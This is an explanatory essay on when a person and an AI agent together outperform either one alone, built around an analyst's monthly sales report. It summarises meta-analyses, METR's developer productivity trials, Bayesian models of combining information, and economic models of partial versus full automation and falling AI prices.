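The simplest precaution is to do some of the work by hand, as pilots do. Building one report a quarter by hand would take the analyst about 41 minutes longer than using agent B, or about 14 minutes a month. She would also clean the data herself, so she might find an error that the agent had been repeating. The evidence from pilots doesn't show whether four reports a year are enough to maintain her skill. A new analyst would need to build more than that, since she has no skill to maintain yet. Bainbridge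 doubts that people understand or remember much of what they learn in a classroom without practical exercises, so a new analyst should probably build several reports by hand before she supervises an agent.

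## Whether person and agent together beat the better of the two

Reviewing the agent's work and keeping up her own skills both take the analyst time. She can justify that time if she and the agent do better together than either would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes human augmentation, where a person with AI does better than the person alone, from synergy, where the two together do better than whichever of them is better alone.

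Many studies test only for augmentation, which means that a person does better with the AI than without it. That is enough if law, ethics or safety rule out full automation. Otherwise a firm should care about synergy, which means that the two together do better than either alone. If the AI does better alone, the firm is paying for human work that makes the results worse.

### How a pair can beat the person and lose to the agent

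Suppose the agent flags 100 orders, each either a duplicate or a genuine sale. Working alone, the analyst would judge 80 of them correctly and the agent 90.

| Who judges the order correctly | Orders |
|---|---|
| Both | 74 |
| Only the agent | 16 |
| Only the analyst | 6 |
| Neither | 4 |

They disagree on 22 orders. If she sees the agent's answers and settles each disagreement by tossing a coin, she gets about 11 of the 22 right, for a total of about 85. This is augmentation, because she would have got 80 alone, but not synergy, because the agent alone would have got 90.

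She needs to settle only 6 of the 22 disagreements correctly to match her own unaided score, but 16 of them, or 73%, to match the agent's. Always accepting the agent's answer would achieve that, but she would add nothing. If she settled all 22 correctly, they would get 96 orders right, so together they could beat the agent alone. Dell'Acqua's recruiters with the stronger algorithm made no such gain, and did worse than if they had always followed it.

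For the monthly report, a fair comparison has to count her time as well as the errors. Take agent B, which gets 60% of reports right, and suppose again that she misses a quarter of its errors and that each missed error adds 200 minutes. Building the report by hand takes 60 minutes, while using B with a nine-minute review takes an average of 37.4, including the time lost to errors. If she forwarded B's reports unopened, she would spend only 3 minutes on instructions, but the errors would bring the average to 83 minutes. She and B together therefore do better than either alone. If B's accuracy rose above about 93% and she still spent nine minutes on each review, forwarding the reports unopened would take less time on average.

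### What the experiments found on average

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare results across different tasks, they used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation of the scores and corrects for small samples.

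On average, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = +0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

Synergy was significantly lower when people had to decide between fixed options (g = −0.27) than when they had to create something open-ended, such as a text or an image (g = +0.19). The figure for creating comes from only 34 results and doesn't differ significantly from zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creating often mixes parts that need human insight with routine parts that an AI can do at least as well as a person. In most of the decision experiments, by contrast, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice. The sales report involves both creating a workbook and deciding whether to delete an order.

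Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered even more. The combination beat both when the person was better (g = +0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One of the underlying studies shows this contrast well because it kept the design, participant pool and AI accuracy the same across different tasks.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
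| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. Another, simpler reason may be that the person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they analysed. A person who is better than the AI can match the better of the two by keeping her own answers, so a few well-chosen changes make the combination better than either alone. If she is worse than the AI, she has to give up most of her own answers just to match it.

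Comparing the pair with the better of the two is a little harsh, because the researchers identified the better one from the results, which a firm can't do in advance, and luck plays some part in which one comes out ahead. Their analysis also leaves out tasks that neither a person nor an AI can do alone. Results varied very widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular job.

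### Newer experiments with generative AI

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, such as programs that classify images. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeat their earlier analysis for generative AI. They cover 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Together, against the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
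| Together, against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The pattern held up, but only 171 of the 1,955 results in the new analysis come from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so there is much less evidence on synergy than the number of papers suggests. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the results. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage and had a second AI agent check more, but they say larger independent checks are still necessary.

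In the 2024 analysis, dividing the work between person and AI made no significant difference, but only three of the experiments had assigned separate parts of a task to each in advance. In the 2026 analysis, experiments with some division of labour showed more augmentation and more synergy. Explanations from the AI had made no difference in 2024 but were associated with more augmentation in 2026, even though they can also lead people to rely on an AI too much. These are comparisons between different experiments, so something else about the experiments could be responsible.

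In the new analysis, AI alone beat people alone by a wider margin in decision tasks, whereas the two were about equally good at creating. This difference in who is better alone may also partly explain why combining people and AI appears to work better for creative tasks, and that advantage could shrink as AI gets better at creating.

### METR's trial with experienced developers

These averages mix speed with accuracy and quality. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial by METR, instead measured how long developers took on work they were going to do anyway. The 16 developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects were large and old, with more than a million lines of code on average and strict standards for contributions.

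The developers listed real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, the researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When they could use AI, they mostly worked in the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. They recorded their own times, including time spent revising the code after another developer reviewed it.

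AI made the tasks take 19% longer. This table shows what that means for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, and what people expected.

| Source of the figure | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 minutes |
| Measured | 119 minutes |

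The gap between perceived and measured speed is the most useful result for anyone deciding whether to use an agent. The developers had done dozens of tasks between them under each condition and were still wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. Their forecasts of task times correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.59 without AI and 0.64 with it), so they weren't bad at judging tasks in general. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which might make an hour feel shorter, but the researchers found no clear evidence that developers were accepting slower work because it was easier.

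Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, but spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and 4% waiting for it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The slowdown was worse on tasks they knew well. The researchers looked at 21 possible causes and found evidence for five: too much optimism about AI, the developers' familiarity with the code, the size of the projects, unreliable AI output, and unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked. The trial had only 16 developers, too few to separate these causes reliably.

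The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 2% to 39% longer. The raw difference was 34%, which the researchers adjusted downwards because the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder. They also warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code. But the analyst, like these developers, is working on something she knows well. She has built her report for years, so she has less to learn from the agent, and it has more ways to fall short of her standards.

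No AI worked alone in the trial, so it tested only for augmentation, meaning whether people did better with AI than without it. The developers also faced a different time pressure from the analyst's, because they often worked alongside the AI, whereas she can do something else while the agent finishes.

### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR tried to update the result with better tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment that began in August 2025. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks.

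METR (2026) estimates that AI shortened tasks by 18% for the ten returning developers (confidence interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer) and by 4% for the 47 new ones (15% shorter to 9% longer). Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

Both estimates are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. If developers hold back the tasks on which AI helps most, the remaining tasks understate its benefit. One participant didn't finish any of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to take part.

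Some developers started an agent and worked on something else while it ran, which made it hard to record how much time each task took. The analyst saves most of her time by working this way. METR concludes that AI probably did speed these developers up by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

Asking people how much AI helps them is no substitute for measuring it. METR surveyed 349 technical workers in 2026, who typically reported that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, but METR notes that respondents have trouble answering complicated quantitative questions accurately. According to Infobae, Anthropic staff estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, and METR treated that as very weak evidence too. Counting output can also mislead. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* describes a Harvard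 study in which developers produced 30% more code but not significantly more finished software.

One way around the refusals is to let everyone use AI and vary the model. In a pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly gave participants one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and eight hours to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight. This suggests that better models now help people considerably more, at least on a task whose result can be timed automatically. The pilot can't show how either group would have compared with people who had no AI, or with the AI alone.

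### Why a good AI can do better without the person

The developers in METR's first trial could ignore the AI even when they were allowed to use it, so if they had known when it would help, they couldn't have lost time on average.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, prove something similar about information. A person who combines her own information with an AI's correctly can't do worse for having seen it, because she can always give it no weight. So the effect of showing her the AI's view has two parts:

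change in performance = value of the AI's new information − cost of using it badly

Correlation neglect is the mistake of treating the AI's view as independent evidence when the person and the AI have drawn on the same sources. Suppose an analyst and an agent each forecast next quarter's sales from the same order history, which makes both forecasts too high. The analyst sees that the agent's forecast is also high and becomes more confident, although both rest on the same evidence.

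In the model, each party's information has a precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its errors. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everybody knew beforehand, τₚ that of the person's own information and τₐ that of the AI's. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's information that the person already has. The expected squared errors are

Person alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τₚ)

AI alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τₐ)

Together, ignoring the overlap: 1 / T + 2λτₐ / T², where T = τ₀ + τₚ + τₐ

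Together, combining correctly: 1 / (τ₀ + τₚ + ν), where ν = (1 − λ)² / (1/τₐ − λ²/τₚ)

When the person ignores the overlap, 1 / T is the error she thinks she is making, and the other term is the extra error from counting the shared evidence twice. If she combines the evidence correctly, only ν matters, which is the precision of the information the AI has and she lacks.

Suppose τ₀ and τₚ are both 1, and she already knows 40% of what the AI knows. The table shows how the errors change as the AI improves.

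| AI's precision | Person alone | AI alone | Together, ignoring the overlap | Together, combining correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.464 | 0.455 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.422 | 0.412 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.350 | 0.327 |

With the two weaker AIs, the combination beats both her and the AI alone, even though she ignores the overlap in what they know. With the strongest, she still does much better than she would alone, but the AI does better without her. This happens once the AI's precision exceeds about 1.7. If she combined the information correctly, she would improve the result whenever she knew something the AI didn't. But with the strongest AI she would reduce the error only from 0.333 to 0.327, and the time she spends isn't counted in the model.

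The combination does worse when more of the AI's information is already available to the person. If she already has two thirds of it, seeing the forecast of an AI with a precision of 0.5 raises her error from 0.500 to 0.507. With these values, once the overlap exceeds three quarters, the combination is never more accurate than both the person alone and the AI alone. It is then best to use whichever of the two is more accurate.

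Two separate sources of evidence can be much more informative than one. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them is available and flags a patient, the chance that the patient has the disease is 6.5%. If both flag the patient and their errors are independent, the chance is 83.1%.

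The paper calls automation "ultimately unavoidable" if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. But if much of what matters never reaches the AI, such as a customer's remark on the telephone, the AI may never do better alone. The theory also assumes that the person knows exactly how reliable each source is and makes only this one mistake. Nobody has yet measured the overlap in real workplaces, so the thresholds are illustrative, and a firm could not use them as settings.

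The model fits METR's finding that developers lost more time on tasks they knew well, because the more a person already knows, the less any AI can add. It also suggests having the agent state which files its forecast relies on, so the analyst can see that the forecast largely repeats her own evidence.

### Sorting cases instead of sharing them

If people are bad at combining an AI's predictions with their own information, a firm can avoid asking them to do it. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023) tested AI assistance with radiologists. In Amin and colleagues' summary, the AI's predictions made diagnoses worse in some situations because the radiologists integrated them imperfectly with their own information.

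The alternative is to give each case to either the person or the agent, as the firm does with its forty monthly reports. In "learning to defer", the AI makes the decision in cases it can handle and passes the rest to a person without revealing its guess.

Suppose the agent is confident about 70 of the 100 suspicious orders and gets 69 of those right, but gets only 21 of the other 30 right. The analyst gets 80% right in both groups. If the agent decides the 70 and she judges the other 30 without seeing its answers, she gets 24 of hers right. Together they get 93 right, more than the agent alone (90) or the analyst alone (80), and she reviews only 30 orders.

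That depends on the agent's confidence being low on the orders where it is weak, and on her being better than the agent on those orders. If she got only 20 of the 30 right, together they would score 89, and the agent would do better alone. Sorting also means that nobody checks the one confident error, and that she works only on hard cases, as Bainbridge's operators did.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) later developed a method for designing the collaboration. According to Amin and colleagues, it searches all possible rules for what the AI reveals to the person, without a detailed model of how people reason. It assumes that a person's chance of classifying a case correctly depends only on the probability the AI assigns to the case. A firm could then measure how often its staff are right at each level of the AI's confidence and choose the best rule.

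Amin and colleagues object that this assumption usually fails when the person and the AI share evidence. The agent might be 60% sure about each of two orders, one because its number is illegible and the other because the agent doesn't know that two regions share a customer. The analyst can't read the number either, but she knows about the customer. A rule based only on the agent's confidence would treat the two orders alike.

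Either way, the firm needs records of how the analyst's and the agent's judgments relate. Amin and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that, except under restrictive conditions, nobody can guarantee without such data that a combined prediction will be better than both individual ones. So the firm should occasionally have the analyst and the agent judge the same orders separately, even if that wastes some time.

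### When a more accurate AI makes a worse team

The AI with the best score may not give the best results when working with a person. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2019) found that an update that makes an AI more accurate can make the team perform worse. Amin and colleagues attribute this to people relying too heavily on the updated AI. The title of Bansal and colleagues' paper describes a trade-off between performance and compatibility, which suggests that the team also does worse because people learn where a particular AI goes wrong, and an update can make that knowledge useless.

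Suppose the agent gets 90 of 100 orders right, and all ten errors involve customers that two regions share. The analyst has learned to check those customers' orders and fixes eight of the errors, so 98 orders end up right. An update then raises the agent's accuracy to 94, but its six errors could now involve any customer. She keeps checking the shared customers and finds and fixes only one error, so 95 orders end up right, three fewer than before the update.

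She would presumably adapt after a few months, unless the next update again changed where the errors occur. A firm can shorten that period by running the new version on old reports with known errors to see where it fails before she has to rely on it.

### The conditions for a gain, and how old the evidence is

The evidence agrees on several conditions, but much of it comes from models that nobody would choose today.

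| Condition | A gain is more likely if | A loss is more likely if | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is better alone | The person is better | The AI is better and the person can overrule it | Experiments published up to June 2023, mostly not with generative AI |
| Kind of task | They create something | They choose between fixed options | The same experiments, with few on creating |
| Division of work | Each does a separate part | Both do the whole task | Generative AI, but only as a correlation |
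| Familiarity | The work is new to the person | She knows it very well | Models from early 2025; the follow-up suggests a speed-up since then |
| Shared information | Each knows things the other doesn't | Both rely on the same evidence | Theory, with some support from radiology in 2023 |
| Predictable errors | The person knows where the AI fails | An update has moved the errors | Research from 2019 |

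Two rows seem to conflict. A person gains synergy when she is better than the AI, yet the most experienced developers lost time. The first result is mostly about accuracy, and she can keep her own answer without losing accuracy. But checking whether the AI's work is any good takes time, so an expert can get better results with an AI and still take longer.

The advice to divide the work between person and agent has the most support from studies of recent systems. It is also consistent with the finding that freelancers were 24.3% faster when they used AI for parts of a task and 17.7% slower when they handed over all of it. Neither those studies nor the freelancer finding shows that dividing the work caused the improvement. The finding that developers were slower with AI is the most likely to be out of date, but there is no good reason to rely on developers' current impressions instead, since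 their earlier impressions of their speed did not match the measurements.

These conditions will apply differently as agents improve, because AI alone will outperform people alone on more tasks, and those are the tasks on which combinations have done worst. That hasn't happened for every task yet. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

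In the sales report, the analyst's advantage over the agent is knowing that two regions share customers, which isn't in any of the files. If she writes that into the agent's instructions, the reports should improve, and her review will then add less to them.

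## How much of a task is worth automating

Telling the agent that two regions share customers takes the analyst almost no effort. Most other improvements cost money, and each tends to cost more than the one before. At some point it is cheaper for a firm to have people do the remaining work than to keep improving the AI.

In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, most of them from MIT and IBM, try to work out how much of a task is worth automating. In their model, a firm can leave a task to people, automate part of it or automate all of it, and it picks whichever costs least. They conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run, not just a step towards full automation. Their results support this much more strongly for firms that build their own AI than for firms that share one.

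### What more accuracy costs

The model covers tasks made up of many separate decisions, such as whether an X-ray shows a disease. A firm takes a general AI model and trains it further on examples of its own task. It can use more examples, train for longer or start from a larger model, but each of these helps less the more of it the firm already has:

H_AI = e^k × (α / D^a + β / T^b + σ / M^c + G)

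H_AI is the uncertainty that the AI leaves unresolved, so lower is better. D is the number of examples, T the number of training steps and M the size of the model. The other letters are constants. As D, T and M grow, the three fractions shrink, but more and more slowly.

To estimate the constants, Li and colleagues trained an image-recognition model in 80 settings, combining four numbers of categories (from 2 to 500), five amounts of data and four model sizes. This table shows how much of the uncertainty the AI would remove with a small and a medium investment, according to the fitted formula.

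| Task | Small investment | Medium investment |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between 2 categories | 80% | 91% |
| Choosing between 500 categories | 35% | 75% |

The medium investment uses four times as many examples and about 100 times as much computation for training. The gain is 11 percentage points on the simple task and 40 on the hard one, where a quarter of the uncertainty remains.

Examples are expensive too, because people have to label them and the firm has to renew them several times a year. At the paper's default prices, each example costs $6.19 over five years, so going from 25,000 to 100,000 adds about $464,000. The firm also pays about $3.5 million over that period for engineers and other specialists, however accurate the AI is.

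### From accuracy to working time

To compare these costs with wages, the model has to convert accuracy into hours saved. It does this with entropy, a measure of how uncertain the answer is before anyone looks at the case. Entropy is higher when there are more possible answers and when they are closer to equally likely. If p is the probability of each answer, then

H_task = −Σ p ln p

Suppose the analyst's firm sorts incoming orders into eight equally common product lines. The entropy of an order's product line is ln 8, or about 2.08 nats. A person can always find the right line with three yes-or-no questions that each halve the possibilities, and each question removes about 0.69 nats.

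Cross-entropy measures the uncertainty that remains once the AI has given a probability for each answer. It is the average, over all orders, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the AI gave to the correct line. If the AI always gives the correct line a 50% chance, the cross-entropy is 0.69, which means about one yes-or-no question is left. Confident mistakes count heavily, as an order whose correct line got only a 1% chance contributes 4.6.

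People make mistakes as well, so the AI doesn't have to remove all of the uncertainty. It only has to get down to H_req, the level that corresponds to the workers' usual error rate. The share of labour it saves is

r = min((H_task − H_AI) / (H_task − H_req), 1)

If H_AI is 0.7 and H_req is 0.2, the AI removes 1.38 of the 1.88 that somebody has to remove, so r is about 0.73. Full automation means r equals 1.

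Usually only part of a job can be automated at all. With δ for that part, w for the wage, τ for the time a person needs per decision and Y for the number of decisions, the labour cost is

[δ(1 − r) + (1 − δ)] w τ Y

If sorting takes up half the job and telephone calls to customers the other half, δ is 0.5. The firm then needs 0.5 × 0.27 + 0.5, or about 63%, of the labour it needed before, a saving of 37%. Even a perfect sorting system would save only 50%.

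### Where the firm should stop

The firm adds the cost of the AI to the cost of labour and looks for the lowest total. Suppose it pays $200,000 a year for the whole job, so $100,000 for the sorting. The AI costs below are invented and double at each step.

| Uncertainty left (H_AI) | Labour saved | Cost of the AI | Net saving | Net saving if ten firms share the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | $47,000 | $10,000 | $37,000 | $46,000 |
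| 0.7 | $73,000 | $20,000 | $53,000 | $71,000 |
| 0.4 | $89,000 | $40,000 | $49,000 | $85,000 |
| 0.2 (full automation) | $100,000 | $80,000 | $20,000 | $92,000 |

A firm on its own saves the most by stopping at 0.7 and having people do the remaining 27% of the sorting. Full automation would be $20,000 cheaper than having people do everything, so a firm that compared only those two options would automate fully and miss out on another $33,000 a year in savings. If engineers cost an extra $60,000 a year regardless of the accuracy, the firm would do better not to automate at all.

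When ten firms share one system and each pays a tenth of the cost, full automation becomes the best choice. The last step saves as much labour as before, but each firm now pays $4,000 for it instead of $40,000.

### One firm or the whole economy

Li and colleagues applied the model to 420 tasks from a US government database of occupations, all of which involve looking at something and classifying it. To find out how accurate people are at these tasks, they surveyed 3,778 "domain experts" in 2023, who were people on the online survey platform Prolific who said they were familiar with the occupation. Each task received about ten answers on average. The language model GPT-4o estimated how many decisions and categories each task involves and how much of it is visual, and five researchers checked its estimates.

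If every firm builds its own system, about 11% of the pay for this visual work is worth automating, with 8.4% through partial automation and 2.4% through full automation. More than 99.99% of firms automate nothing. The 11% comes from a small number of very large employers, because a firm has to save about $700,000 a year in labour to cover the cost of the engineers. The analyst's firm spends 480 hours a year on its forty monthly reports, which is less than $30,000 at $60 an hour, so it would never build its own system for them.

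The figure for engineers, adjusted for wage growth, comes from a single IBM project that forecast time series and didn't involve images. A firm that could build a system more cheaply would find more tasks worth automating, so the 11% is rough.

Much more of the work is worth automating when firms share a system. If all the firms in a narrowly defined industry share one for each task, 96.7% of the pay is worth automating. If the whole economy shares one, the figure is 99.6%, of which 95.8 percentage points are full automation. Where partial automation was best at the industry level, the AI still did 93.4% of the visual work on average.

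How much work is left for people depends on how complicated the task is. At the industry level, the model automates about 24% of airport security screeners' working time, almost all of it through full automation. Most of their visual tasks involve 15 categories or fewer. Zoologists spend 13% of their time on visual tasks with more than 250 categories, and the model automates only about 6% of their working time, all of it through partial automation.

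Li and colleagues describe economy-wide sharing as an upper bound, since it requires a task to be the same everywhere, and many tasks aren't. For example, a shared system wouldn't have information on which of the analyst's regions have customers in common. But firms already rent language models from a few suppliers, so for AI agents, sharing is more realistic than each firm building its own system. With sharing, full automation is mostly the best choice in the model.

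(Even then, the work worth automating comes to less than 4% of all US pay, because most work isn't visual classification.)

### Do people only have to do what is left?

The formula for r treats the AI's work and human work as perfect substitutes, so if the AI removes 73% of the uncertainty, people need only 27% of the time. Li and colleagues cite experiments from the 1950s in which reaction times rose linearly with entropy, and later studies of reading and of simple choices. Those tasks take seconds, and people start each one from the beginning rather than picking up a decision that a machine has half finished.

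A clerk still has to open and read the order to choose between the last two product lines. If opening and reading take half of the sorting time, and only the other half depends on the number of possibilities, the AI saves 37% of the sorting time instead of 73%. The model also leaves out the time spent reviewing the AI's decisions.

Two very different AIs can also have the same cross-entropy. One narrows every order down to two equally likely lines. Another picks one line with 93% confidence every time and is wrong on 14% of orders. Both have a cross-entropy of about 0.7, so r is 0.73 for both. A clerk using the first AI knows exactly what is left to decide, but nothing distinguishes the second AI's wrong orders from its right ones, so the clerk has to check them all or accept a 14% error rate.

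An AI's output may also change how people do the rest of the work. Li and colleagues report that Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people give an AI's predictions too little weight and make less effort when the AI seems confident. Once the AI decides the cases it is sure about, showing people its predictions for the rest adds little. This is another reason to divide cases between the AI and people instead of having them share each decision, but the saving would then depend on how long the remaining cases take.

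Many tasks involve several decisions, and in the model, the more decisions a task has, the more accurate the AI must be on each. Inspecting a light truck, for instance, takes about 20 checks. To match workers who get 5% of inspections wrong, the AI can err on only 0.25% of checks. This adjustment is sensible if errors are independent, and it makes fully automating long tasks much more expensive.

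Li and colleagues expect their results to extend to language models, because these also improve more slowly as developers spend more on them, so a similar cost curve is plausible. But the labour side of their model needs a list of possible answers. A sales report has many correct workbooks and countless wrong ones, so nobody can list them or calculate H_task. The formula also omits repair cost.

The paper fits the model to data but doesn't compare its predicted savings with the hours people actually worked. Its analysis of costs seems sound, since greater accuracy does cost more, but its analysis of labour probably overstates the value of the AI's help.

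### What happens when AI gets cheaper

In the invented example, the last step to full automation costs a firm an extra $40,000 and saves it less than $11,000 in labour. The step becomes worthwhile if AI costs fall to a little over a quarter of what they were. Rising costs per step can therefore delay full automation, but they can't prevent it if the whole cost curve keeps falling. Full automation would stay out of reach only if no amount of money could buy the required accuracy. The formula has a constant, G, that could set such a limit, but Li and colleagues' estimate of it is negative, so their fitted curve has no floor above zero. (They warn against using the curve far outside the range they tested.)

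*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measures how fast AI is getting cheaper by calculating what it cost to reach a given score on three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. It uses the models that offered the best value at the time and counts all the text a model generated while working, not just the price per word.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price | 90% confidence interval |
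|---|---|---|
| Advanced science questions | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| Competition mathematics | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| Real software problems | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

The software problems are most like an agent's work, but that estimate is based on only 13 data points and doesn't rule out a rise in price. Prices also fell much faster at high levels of performance than at low ones. On the science questions, they fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

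Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the newest models were larger and reasoned at greater length. A firm that always buys the best model therefore pays more over time, even though the same capability gets cheaper.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a slower decline. His index covers models at all levels of ability, not just the cheapest at each level, and adjusts their prices per token (a short piece of text) for ability. The adjusted price fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Suppliers hardly changed the prices of models already on sale, so the adjusted price fell mainly when new models offered more ability for similar money. Two months in 2025 account for half of the decline, and the adjusted price did not fall from January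 to July 2026.

A firm cares more about the price of a finished task than the price of a token, since a model that uses more tokens can cost more per task even when each token is cheaper. The evidence conflicts on whether the price per task is falling. Zhu cites an estimate by Emberson and Roodman (2026) that the cost of completing tasks has fallen about thirteen-fold a year since 2023. Zhu's own data don't establish any decline per task, but they can't refute that estimate because they use token counts from a single measurement in mid-2026 and cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Emberson and Roodman's data.

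The differences greatly affect how long partial automation lasts. This table applies each rate to the invented example, assuming all of the firm's AI costs fall at that rate.

| Yearly fall in AI costs | Source of the rate | Time until full automation is cheapest |
|---|---|---|
| None | Zhu, January to July 2026 | Never |
| 1.22-fold | Li and colleagues' assumption for computing hardware | 6.7 years |
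| 1.67-fold (40%) | Zhu, whole period | 2.6 years |
| 5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, lower end | 10 months |
| 13-fold | Emberson and Roodman | 6 months |

Some costs won't fall like this. A firm that builds its own system spends mainly on wages if it needs many engineers and labelled examples, and wages don't fall with the price of tokens. The price data are more relevant to a firm that rents an agent.

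For a rented agent, however, the price of the AI is often already small compared with the cost of people's time, as it was in the comparison of freelancers and agents on 16 tasks. Even if agent B were free, the analyst would still spend an average of 19.2 minutes per report, because the time she saves doesn't depend on the agent's price. Cheaper AI would save her time only indirectly, for instance if the firm could then afford a more accurate model.

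Partial automation may therefore last, mostly because the analyst has to find the agent's errors and knows things it doesn't. Cheaper tokens don't remove either reason. Li and colleagues give a different reason, which is that the firm in their model stops automating when more accuracy is too expensive. Partial automation could also persist across the economy even as individual tasks become fully automated, because firms would start using expensive new models on harder tasks.

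### How partial automation can raise demand for people

Li and colleagues assume a fixed amount of work, so any labour the AI saves disappears from the job. But if part of a job gets cheaper, firms may want more of the whole job done and so need more people for the rest. *Automation, Partial and Full* (Growiec, 2021) shows why it matters whether any essential part is left for people.

In his model, a task has two sub-tasks, and neither can replace the other. Within a sub-task, machines can replace people if the technology allows it. Under partial automation, machines can do only the first sub-task. Under full automation, they can do both. If the two sub-tasks have equal weight, a simplified version of his formula for total output is

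T = (½ T₁^ε + ½ T₂^ε)^(1/ε), where ε < 0

T₁ and T₂ are the outputs of the two sub-tasks, and a more negative ε means extra output of one makes up less for a shortage of the other. Suppose ε is −1, machines do all of the first sub-task, and people produce one unit of the second.

| Machines' output (T₁) | Total output | People's share of income | People's pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.5 |
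| 3 | 1.5 | 75% | 1.13 |
| 9 | 1.8 | 90% | 1.62 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 100% | 2 |

When machines produce nine times as much, total output rises by only 80%, because the human sub-task limits it. People's pay more than triples, since their work is now the scarce part. If they can choose how much to work, they also work more.

Full automation reverses this. Once machines are productive enough to do the second sub-task too, output grows with the machines, and people's share of income shrinks towards zero. In the simplest version of the model, wages stop rising. If people and machines are not quite interchangeable, even within a sub-task, wages do rise, but more slowly than output. Employment falls in both versions.

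Even when machines can do both sub-tasks, they at first do only the one they are better at, and people's pay rises just as it would under partial automation. Rising pay in an occupation therefore does not prove that people will always be needed there.

In the sales report example, suppose the agent does everything except the data cleaning, which takes the analyst 15 minutes per report. Forty reports then need 10 hours of human work a month instead of 40. If cheaper reports lead the firm to order more than 160 a month, it needs more human hours than it did without the agent. If the agent can also clean the data, and nobody reviews the result, the firm can order any number of reports without needing the analyst.

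Growiec's result is theoretical, and his examples fit it only loosely. He contrasts Kodak, which employed nearly 145,300 people at its peak, with Instagram, which was founded by a team of fifteen. He also presents Amazon as a bookseller that needs no human input, although people still pack and deliver its books. The study of GitHub developers found an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which corresponds to an ε of −3. This offers some indirect support for his assumption that sub-tasks can't easily replace each other.

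The model also assumes that every worker can do every sub-task. Growiec acknowledges that if some people can't do the part that remains, partial automation can already put them out of work. A clerk who used to copy figures between files, for example, may not know enough about the firm's customers to clean the data. Growiec also leaves out new tasks, which could create work for people even after machines have taken over all the old ones.

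The boundary between the two sub-tasks can also move. Growiec notes that automation can advance by splitting the human part into smaller pieces and automating some of them. In data cleaning, for example, the agent could find the matching orders and leave the analyst only the decision that depends on knowing the customers.
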